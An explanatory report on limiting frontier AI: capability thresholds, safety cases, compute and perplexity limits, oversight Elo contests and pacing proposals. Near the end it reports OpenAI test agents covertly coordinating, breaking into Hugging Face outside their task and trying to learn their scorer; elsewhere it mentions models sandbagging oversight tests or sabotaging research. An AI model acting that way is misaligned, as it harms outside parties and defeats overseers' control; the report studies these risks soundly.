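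A company shouldn't keep a bad threshold just for consistency, and OpenAI said it was tightening its standards. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a threshold because it learned something or because it wants to release a product. A company could make this easier by applying a looser threshold only to models it hasn't begun to train, so that it couldn't loosen the threshold for a model it had already tested.

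### Outside testers and safety cases

Independent testers can at least apply the same test to every company's models. The UK's AI Security Institute ran the simulated network attack on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so anyone can compare them. Safeguards are harder for outsiders to check, because they would need to know how often criminals get through a company's vetting and monitoring, and how well the company protects its models' weights from theft. Anterola and colleagues found no institution with the power to demand this information and enforce a common threshold.

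Another response is to require developers to argue that a model is safe, instead of waiting for a test to show that it is dangerous. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method to industries where accidents can kill. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to explain why a model is safe enough to develop and to release.

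In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before training continues. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, so in principle gaps in the tests would count against the developer.

A safety case for further training has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet, so the developer must predict which abilities the training will produce. OpenAI's late discovery of what Astra could do suggests that such predictions are unreliable. One solution is to include checkpoints in the safety case. For example, a developer might argue that its security is adequate for a model that completes fewer than 20 percent of simulated attacks, and commit to stopping for a new assessment if the model reaches 20 percent. The safety case would then contain its own capability threshold, with the reasons for it written down in advance.

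Someone still has to decide whether the argument in a safety case is good enough. Unless that person has the power to refuse, as a nuclear inspector does, the safety case can become another document in which a company justifies going ahead.

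## Choosing a measurement that can trigger a limit

A capability test covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of, and models can outgrow it within months. A single number that tracked every kind of ability would avoid both problems. Governments have mostly used the amount of computation that goes into training. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Neither number measures any particular harm, so anyone who uses one to set a limit has to argue that the risk of catastrophe, meaning mass death or a permanent loss of human control, rises as computation increases or perplexity falls.

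### Counting training computation

Developers can estimate the computation in a training run from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (mostly the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about 4 more.

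A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is just under the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and training on another 2 trillion tokens would put the model over it. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The formula should count only active parameters, because many models use only part of the network for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active at a time. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the active parameters give 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's line. Counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the line.

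### Why the lines are at 10^25 and 10^26

EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. The European Commission said at the time that this covered the most advanced models, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 training operations, about five times as many as GPT-4 used, so that it would apply to the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York adopted the same number in their laws.

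Officials based both thresholds on the best models that existed at the time, rather than on an estimate of harm, and set each one just below or just above those models. Aviation regulators similarly started from the accident rate they had already achieved. Using existing models was reasonable when nobody knew what the next ones would do, but it ties the thresholds to the state of AI in 2023.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP. Nobody outside the companies has an exact count, because the leading developers rarely publish their training compute any more. Epoch AI projected that about ten models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed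 10^26.

### How a fixed line goes out of date

As companies spend more on training, models that are no longer remarkable end up above the line. Better algorithms and data have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the computation needed for a given ability falls to a tenth after

t = ln 10 / ln r

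years. At 3 times a year, this takes about 2.1 years. At 6 times a year, it takes about 1.3.

The lower rate is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), a study by Epoch AI researchers and others, found that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of a little under 3 each year. The uncertainty was large, from five months to fourteen. Halving every five months would be a factor of more than 5 each year.

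The EU set its threshold three years ago, in December 2023. An ability that needed 10^25 FLOP then would now need about 4 × 10^23 at the lower rate and 5 × 10^22 at the higher one. To keep catching models with that ability, a regulator would have had to lower the threshold by a factor of 27 or 216, respectively.

Whether the compute threshold should fall over time depends on the danger. A model that can help someone make a known pathogen is just as dangerous when it takes less computation to train, so a threshold for that danger should fall as the computation required falls. Abilities that nobody has seen before will probably appear first in the largest models, so a threshold for those should rise as the largest training runs grow. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year.

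Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe both effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Greater efficiency gives more people access to an existing ability, while the companies with the most chips use the same improvements to build more capable models. Those companies will therefore tend to discover a dangerous ability first, which gives everyone else some time to prepare before it becomes cheap. A threshold that rises with the frontier can provide this warning, but it no longer covers the cheaper models that later gain the same ability.

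### A first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for the current thresholds to reduce risk much. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023 that much smaller models soon outperformed, including the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. By the formula, training Llama took about a fifth as much computation as training Falcon. Better data, further training and the use of tools can all improve a model while adding little to its FLOP count.

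Hooker also objects that governments gave little justification for the numbers they chose, and that hardly any model in use at the time exceeded them. The rules therefore focused on speculative future dangers instead of existing harms. If governments insist on thresholds, she wants the thresholds to change as the field does and to combine computation with other indicators of risk.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that computation is a crude proxy for risk, but defend it because its practical advantages are hard to find together in any other measure. It correlates with a model's ability, and developers can calculate it easily before training begins. Outsiders can check a company's figure against how many chips it used and for how long. A threshold wouldn't affect small companies and universities, which can't afford training runs large enough to reach it. Heim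 and Koessler would use computation as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, but not to decide which safeguards a model needs.

Suppose developers release 2,000 models in a year, and ten are dangerous. Fifty models exceed the computation threshold, including eight of the dangerous ones. Inspectors who tested only those 50 would find eight of the ten dangerous models with a fortieth of the work. But if the government banned everything above the threshold, it would block 42 harmless models and still allow two dangerous ones. A hard cap on computation, such as Aguirre's, therefore needs a much stronger argument than a filter does.

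Hooker's criticism is still a problem for the filter, because every improvement in efficiency lets more of the dangerous models fall below the threshold. If the filter caught only three of the ten, the inspectors would be wasting most of their effort. Heim and Koessler's defence works as long as the most dangerous models are also among the most expensive to train.

### Computation at the time of use

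A model can also become more capable after training if it uses more computation when it runs. Running a model takes about two operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, so the example model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. An attacker who runs it for 100 million tokens uses about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/450,000 of the computation used in the training run.

A budget of 100 million tokens clearly improved results in the simulated network attack. The extra computation is tiny compared with the amount used in training, and a rule based on training wouldn't count any of it. A limit on the speed of computation wouldn't necessarily help either. At Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^20 FLOP a second, many copies working in parallel could process all those tokens in a fifth of a second.

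A regulator could lower the training threshold to allow for this, but would have to guess how much extra computation users will run and how much it will help, which varies widely by task. Extra computation helps most with problems where a system can check its own attempts, such as mathematics and hacking, and probably helps less when the system lacks a fact it needs.

### What perplexity measures

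A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its perplexity on a piece of text is

perplexity = e^(−(1/n) × the sum of ln p)

where n is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose the text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their natural logarithms add up to about −4.6, which makes an average of −1.15, and e^1.15 is about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between 3.2 equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1.

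Researchers usually quote the logarithm, 1.15 in this example, which they call log-perplexity or loss. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this number, so developers already measure it constantly.

Predicting text well can require intelligence. A model that has to predict the last line of a calculation will do better if it can do the calculation, and the same is true of a proof or a computer program. Models soon learn to predict easy tokens, such as a closing bracket, so much of the remaining improvement has to come from tokens that require some understanding.

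The text must be new to the model, because a model that has seen it before could score well from memory. OpenAI therefore tests its models on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. A Weights & Biases write-up of GPT-4.5's development describes this practice as an alternative to public benchmarks, whose questions often appear in training data. The code is a fixed snapshot, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so scores from different years come from the same test.

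### Pachocki's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released these scores for its models since GPT-3.5. He thinks of pretraining as creating a model's intelligence, and of later training and clever prompts as drawing out its latent abilities.

The table gives the scores he discusses. The third column shows each score as the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token (a geometric mean), assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

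| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37 percent | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40 percent | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | over 45 percent | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A later model that OpenAI tried on open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47 percent | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
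| Expected next | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51 percent | Unknown |

These small differences add up over many tokens. A model at 0.76 gives an average stretch of 100 tokens a probability about 10 billion times higher than a model at 0.99 does. The step from 0.76 to 0.70 is smaller than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and says that possibly nobody is testing for them yet. He stresses that the earlier abilities weren't predictable from the scores either. The scores are easier to predict. The GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes how OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on the company's internal code from smaller models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. A company could therefore estimate before a training run whether a model would cross a perplexity limit, but not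 what the model would be able to do if it did.

Pachocki wants a limit soon because AI may start to improve pretraining. When OpenAI upgraded to the model at 0.76, it began solving open mathematical problems one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as early as 2027, because researchers in that field have often overlooked simple ideas for years. He expects AI to help with safety research too, but not quickly enough to keep up. He attributes OpenAI's rapid progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and more computation, though AI has already contributed to the design of the latest models.

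He proposes that developers agree on a first limit on ability, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit to staying below it until they can understand and monitor AI much better. They would define that improvement as a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well as models improve, and models to recognise more often when they are being tested.

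Pachocki did not give a level or date for the first limit, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also did not say what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. A complete rule might forbid companies to train a model that scores below 0.70 on a common test until outside testers had found that monitors catch 99 percent of planted sabotage. Both numbers are invented, and choosing real ones would be most of the work of writing such a rule.

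Perplexity has one clear advantage over computation. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed to reach a given score, the limit still applies at that score, so it doesn't go out of date as 10^25 has. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, considers perplexity much better than computation alone for this reason, though he isn't sure it is exactly the right measure.

### Abilities that don't show up in the score

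Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't reflect progress outside pretraining, such as models learning to reason step by step. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's own chart despite coming out almost three years apart, as thezvi points out. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from further training and the shift to reasoning models.

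Other measures rose steeply during those years. The best reasoning models' score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, rose from 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024 to 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025.

If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go below 0.85, GPT-5 would presumably have been allowed, even though OpenAI treated it as having reached the company's High threshold for biological weapons. A perplexity limit would not have restricted the main source of progress in that period.

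If Pachocki is right that further training only draws out latent abilities from pretraining, a limit on perplexity does cap what anyone can eventually get out of a model, but whoever sets the limit has to allow for methods that nobody has invented yet. GPT-4's score would then measure its potential, much of which took years to find.

The evidence for this picture is mixed. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that, given many attempts at each problem, base models eventually solved more problems than the versions trained with reinforcement learning. That fits the idea that the ability was already there. But *ProRL* (2025) reports that longer reinforcement learning produced solutions that the base model didn't find in any number of attempts the researchers tried. If further training can create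 abilities as well as reveal them, there is no known limit on how capable a low-scoring base model could become.

It's also unclear how much of the link between perplexity and ability is causal. thezvi doesn't doubt that the mathematical results appeared when OpenAI upgraded its model, but he notes that almost everything about AI improves over time, so any two measures of progress will tend to move together. Pachocki's account rests on only a few steps in one company's models. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind say that low perplexity doesn't prove accuracy. A model can predict people's writing very well even when that writing is false.

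### The unknown floor

Nobody can predict text perfectly, because writers make choices that the earlier text doesn't determine. Pachocki says that the lowest possible log-perplexity is therefore above zero, but nobody knows what it is. As models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability.

This makes it hard to know how far away a limit is. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss, the amount above the floor, shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.1), where C is the computation. If the floor is 0.30, reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.68 reduces the avoidable part from 0.46 to 0.38 and takes about 7 times as much computation. If the floor is 0.60, the same step halves the avoidable part, from 0.16 to 0.08, and takes about 1,000 times as much. The exponent and both floors are invented. Companies could therefore agree on a limit of 0.68 but have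 very different ideas of how much progress it rules out.

### Comparing one company with another

Different companies' scores aren't directly comparable, partly because models divide text into tokens in different ways. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and another splits it into 200, and both give the whole passage a probability of e^(−200). They have predicted it equally well, but the first model's log-perplexity is 0.8 and the second's is 1.0.

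OpenAI's own chart may have this problem, because OpenAI switched tokenisers with GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the figures might not correct for the change.

Dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens solves the problem. In the example, both models need about 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies might have to report their scores this way. Microsoft has so far avoided the problem because it uses the same tokeniser as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. It reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which Suleyman described as similar to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

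The choice of text is harder to standardise. OpenAI's code may resemble its models' other training data, which would give them an advantage over a competitor's models. A model's score on code may also reveal little about its ability in biology. Pachocki accepts that code is a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they trained on. A common test would need several kinds of text, and somebody would have to keep it secret, because a model that had trained on it would score too well.

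A limit would also reverse companies' incentives. They now want the lowest score they can get, but a company trying to avoid a limit would want a higher one. It could leave text like the test set out of its training data. It could also flatten the model's probabilities, which raises perplexity without changing which token is most likely. An inspector with access to the model could detect the flattening fairly easily by adjusting the probabilities before scoring them. Omitted training text would be harder to detect, especially if it had little to do with the dangerous ability.

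For now, outsiders can't check the figures, because the test set is OpenAI's private code and OpenAI doesn't release the base models in its chart. Toby Ord, one of the philosophers behind the formula for flawed safety arguments, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi thinks this is possible but unlikely, and adds that OpenAI admits the test set is small. An independent laboratory could settle the question by running the test on OpenAI's premises, without taking away the code or the weights.

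Other companies would also need to take part. Anthropic had published no comparable scores when thezvi called on it to release them. He thinks the restrictions that followed its recent stock market listing may prevent it from publishing any before 14 December. He also argues that scores would be useful even before anyone can compare companies, because they would show how fast each company's models are improving.

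Computation and perplexity have different weaknesses, so a regulator could use both. Before training starts, the regulator could use computation to decide which runs to watch. Perplexity would show whether better algorithms had made a smaller run just as powerful. Neither measurement would show that a model had become dangerous through further training or long use, so the regulator would still need capability tests.

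### Limits relative to people

Eight days after Pachocki's proposal, Altman and Brockman called for limits on superintelligence in *People must remain in control of the future*. They would let the limits change as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of "model IQ" and would use it with other evaluations to set the thresholds. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what their models do.

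Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, also notes that the proposal lacks a first limit, a verifier and a penalty. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, more bluntly calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

That is a little unfair, because a limit that may rise only after developers meet a condition is still a limit until they do. But the proposal describes only reasons to raise the limit. If monitoring turned out to be worse than expected, or a new attack defeated a safeguard, a sensible rule would lower it. OpenAI also admits that applying the standards will require judgment, but it doesn't say whose.

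Perplexity can't show how far a model is above people, because people are very bad at predicting tokens. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, which nobody would have called superintelligent. A perplexity limit can cap how good a model is, but comparing the model with people requires a different measurement.

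"Model IQ" doesn't supply one either. An IQ score ranks a person among other people, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 200 would correspond to about one person in 76 billion, which is far more people than are alive. A model that surpassed the best humans would have nobody to be ranked against. A score of 200 also doesn't mean twice the intelligence of 100.

Brock (2026) argues in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that the problem is more basic, because nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts at all, whatever it turns out to be. He quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence, as a measurable capacity, is whatever intelligence tests test. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later collected about 70 definitions, no two of which quite agreed.

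Current models give him some support. GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what its user wants, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It's hard to say how much smarter than a person such a system is, because that depends on the task. A limit on average ability across tasks could allow a model that was very bad at most tasks but dangerously good at one.

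Still, "how much better" has a clear meaning in a particular contest. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player who is d points stronger can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of 0.91. This requires no theory of intelligence, only a record of who beats whom.

A limit meant to preserve human control could be based on a contest between the model and the people supervising it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives one Elo rating to the overseer and another to the system trying to get past it. Testers could plant sabotage in a model's work and count how often the overseers find it. If they had to find at least 91 percent, the model's rating would have to be at least 400 points below theirs. This test is close to OpenAI's criterion of monitorability, and it measures the gap that matters for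 control. A model could be far better than anyone at mathematics and still pass if people could check its proofs.

The result would depend on how closely the planted sabotage resembled real sabotage, and a model that recognised the test might deliberately lose. It would also depend on who counts as the overseer, because people increasingly use other AI systems to monitor models. With better AI monitors, the same people would catch more sabotage. Under OpenAI's principle, the limit could then rise because human capabilities had grown, even if the people themselves understood less of what the models were doing.

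## Limiting the pace of development

A limit on pace makes companies develop AI more slowly, so that safety research has time to catch up. Unlike a limit on capability or perplexity, it doesn't fix how far they may go. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, the outcome that the main proposals and calculations are about.

### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

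Slowing down doesn't make people safer by itself. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished two sources of danger, and Gan bases his analysis of pacing on this distinction. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world, and it grows the longer the model is in use. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it adds up with each gain in ability, however long the gain takes.

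If companies take twice as long to make the same progress, they add months of state hazard and leave the step hazard unchanged. A pause stops the step hazard only temporarily, because the same steps still lie ahead. The extra time reduces the total risk only if people use it to make the later models safer.

Suppose a company plans four upgrades in a year. Each adds 0.05 to the cumulative hazard, and running its models adds 0.005 a month. The total is 0.26, which means a 23 percent chance of catastrophe. If the company first waits a year and learns nothing, running its models during the wait adds 0.06, so the total rises to 0.32 and the chance to 27 percent. If safety research during that year halves all the later hazard, the total is 0.06 + 0.13, or 0.19, and the chance falls to 17 percent. With these invented numbers, waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe if the research removes more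 than about 23 percent of the later hazard.

Gan's general condition for a short pause is that each month of it reduces the total hazard if

m × A > w

where A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, m is the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the hazard of running the current model for that month. Early on, A is large and w is small, so waiting is cheap. In his main scenario, which lasts 18 months at full speed, a pause stops paying around month 16. By then the current model is itself very dangerous and little of the journey remains to protect.

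Companies keep adding chips during a pause, so when they resume, they pass through the later stages of development faster and spend less time with each dangerous model. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after month 13.

This benefit depends on a step being no more dangerous when a company takes it quickly. But many people worry that a stock of unused chips would lead to a sudden, uncontrolled leap when a pause ended. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* concludes that society should try hard to become able to restrain AI, but that advocates should accept that the trade-offs could make particular ways of doing so not worthwhile.

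### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set out four ways for the US government to slow AI development by American companies. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their computation to serve customers, leaving none for training. They could partly get around the restriction by generating training data beforehand, and their engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply. The group regards a pause as a stopgap until the government has something better.

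A less drastic rule would set minimum shares of computation, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. But much research serves both safety and capability, and a company knows far better than an inspector which one it is pursuing. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then pay for all of it and share the benefit with its competitors. The group would start the safety share at about 5 percent, in case companies managed to misuse all of it.

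The government could instead let companies use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This delays the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself. The rule also slows companies more when AI is speeding up research more, so people who doubt that self-improvement will be fast should expect it to have little effect on companies' progress.

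The last option is a ceiling on each company's risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would forecast that risk over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. If a company caught its model trying to influence the next one, a ceiling would give it a reason to withdraw the model at once, whereas minimum shares of computation would only slow the company down. The group prefers this option in principle, but companies would press for favourable estimates, and a hostile government could use the assessors' judgment to punish a company it disliked.

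felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, also prefers to limit the computation that companies put into internal research. He thinks taxes on tokens, bans on new data centres and six-month halts to training all have serious drawbacks on their own.

### What 1 percent a month adds up to

The AI Futures Project's example ceiling is 1 percent a month for each company. With three companies the cumulative hazard over a year is 3 × 12 × 0.01, or 0.36, and the chance of catastrophe is

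1 − e^(−0.36)

or about 30 percent. A fourth company under the same ceiling would raise it to 38 percent. A ceiling for each company therefore doesn't limit the total unless the government also limits the number of companies or divides a fixed allowance among them. To keep the total for three companies to 1 percent a year, each would have to stay below about 0.03 percent a month.

The group thinks companies would struggle to achieve even 1 percent while their models were changing so quickly. For example, they might need a plan for a training run that produced a more capable model than they expected.

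### Gan's ceiling and deadline

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a government could promise to cap both risk and delay. The cap on delay matters because a foreign rival might overtake a country that waits too long. The answer depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

His model follows a company from the point at which AI fully automates coding to the point at which it dominates top human experts. The company divides its computation among customers, capability research and safety research. Its hazard per month is

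(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard of its current model, k is the step hazard for each unit of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and every later one.

In the main scenario, the hazard may not exceed 0.0492 a month for all three companies together, or about 0.016 for each. No stage may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Development at full speed takes 18 months, so a company has at most 30 months to finish.

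Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the company has to halve it about 5.8 times. If it put all its computation into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, so it would need at least 17.2 months. That fits into 30 months, but if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as he assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

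Gan then constructs a policy that can keep them, which he calls learn-then-replay. For a year, the company puts all its computation into safety and makes no progress in capability, while its computing power quadruples. It can then follow the full-speed development path exactly a year late, using 12.5 percent of its computation instead of 50. The other 87.5 percent goes to safety research.

Limiting the pace of development works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. If research is between 0.57 and 0.69 times as productive, he can't say whether any policy would work.

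Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services. They would get nothing for the first 30 months, but the services that follow are so much more valuable that the five-year loss is low. With no customers for two and a half years, the company would also have to find someone else to pay for its data centres. If a government could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, a less strict version would be enough. The company would learn for 7.5 months and keep serving customers during the replay. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, and the risk would again be 8 percent.

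### Which inputs are judgments

Most of the numbers behind these results are judgments. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent risk, the three companies and the year of permissible delay from the AI Futures Project's worked example. He chose other inputs as illustrations, including computing power that doubles every six months and an even split between state and step hazard.

Even the estimate of safety research's productivity is based on a judgment. The AI Futures Project guessed that a ceiling could reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates that a month of ordinary safety research must then remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. A government that required productivity of 0.69 would be requiring 69 percent of that rate, which is derived from a guess. Gan acknowledges this and says the formulas don't depend on the particular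 numbers.

The results also depend on early safety research still keeping much stronger models safe. If half of that knowledge becomes useless, learn-then-replay needs research to be more productive than Gan assumes. He also assumes that the company obeys the rule and that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts.

Keeping both promises doesn't guarantee a low total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Learn-then-replay has a much lower total risk only because it stays far below the ceiling most of the time. A cap on cumulative hazard over the whole period would limit that risk directly.

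Gan also compared several rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works. He adjusted each rule to use a year of delay, and in every case assumed a 75 percent risk at full speed.

| Rule | What inspectors have to check | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | How companies use their computation | Falls by 15 to 71 points |
| Pause, with the freed computation going to safety | That capability research has stopped and safety research is genuine | Falls by 21 to 68 points |
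| Older models for research | Which model the researchers use | Between a 12-point rise and a 36-point fall |
| Risk ceiling | The hazard itself | Between a 24-point rise and a 74-point fall |

A ceiling can backfire because it slows a company only when its models are already dangerous, and each extra month then adds a lot of state hazard. The length of the delay is also hard to predict. Gan's ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as he assumes, 25 months if half as productive, and 52 months if a quarter as productive. A government worried about a rival would probably abandon the ceiling before accepting a delay of more than four years. With rules about computation, by contrast, the government knows how long the delay will be but not how much safety it will get.

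### When to slow down

In Gan's main scenario, a single year-long pause works best at the very beginning. If the company moves its research computing to safety during the pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent. If safety research becomes three times as productive on stronger models and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to start the pause moves to month 9, but waiting until then lowers the risk only from 30 to 27 percent.

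The AI Futures Project puts more weight on slowing development later, because stronger AI systems could help with safety research. Its members agree that aggressive limits should begin roughly when AI fully automates coding. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether such limits would be useful today. Waiting for an agreed milestone is risky because people might recognise it only after AI has passed it.

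A government could also adjust the pace as it learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), cited by Gan, show that when a society doesn't know how it will find out about a technology's dangers, an adaptive speed limit, which changes with the evidence, gives the best worst-case guarantee. This is an argument against fixing one speed for years, though an adaptive limit helps only if the regulator gets the evidence and can act on it quickly.

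### The Hugging Face incident and the staff letter

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, models had shared a message board for months during training, and OpenAI noticed only after the break-in.

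Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but the incident was alarming because it combined two failures that people had mostly discussed in theory. The agents pursued a goal their developers hadn't given them, and the developers didn't know the agents could cooperate.

At the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to a passage quoted by Reece (2026), society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks. The letter asks governments to prepare to slow down, not to do so immediately. That probably made it easier to sign for people who disagree about how close the danger is.

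### Amodei's two essays

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) went further and called for an immediate slowdown. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which convinced him that a more capable swarm with the same faults could be catastrophic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

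Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones that existed then. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment. Gan's model explicitly makes the same bet on safety research, and neither Gan nor Amodei puts a number on it.

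The essay proposes three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with ongoing access like that of employees. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with their governments' help. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

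A promise to go slowly is worth little unless outside evaluators can check it. Banking regulators already place supervisors inside some banks. But by the end of November, thezvi thought that the AI companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, because they had found it expensive and annoying to provide while protecting their trade secrets.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), outlines five principles for a law. They include risk assessments before training, and testing backed by a government power to block a model. The most novel is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026),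 he compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

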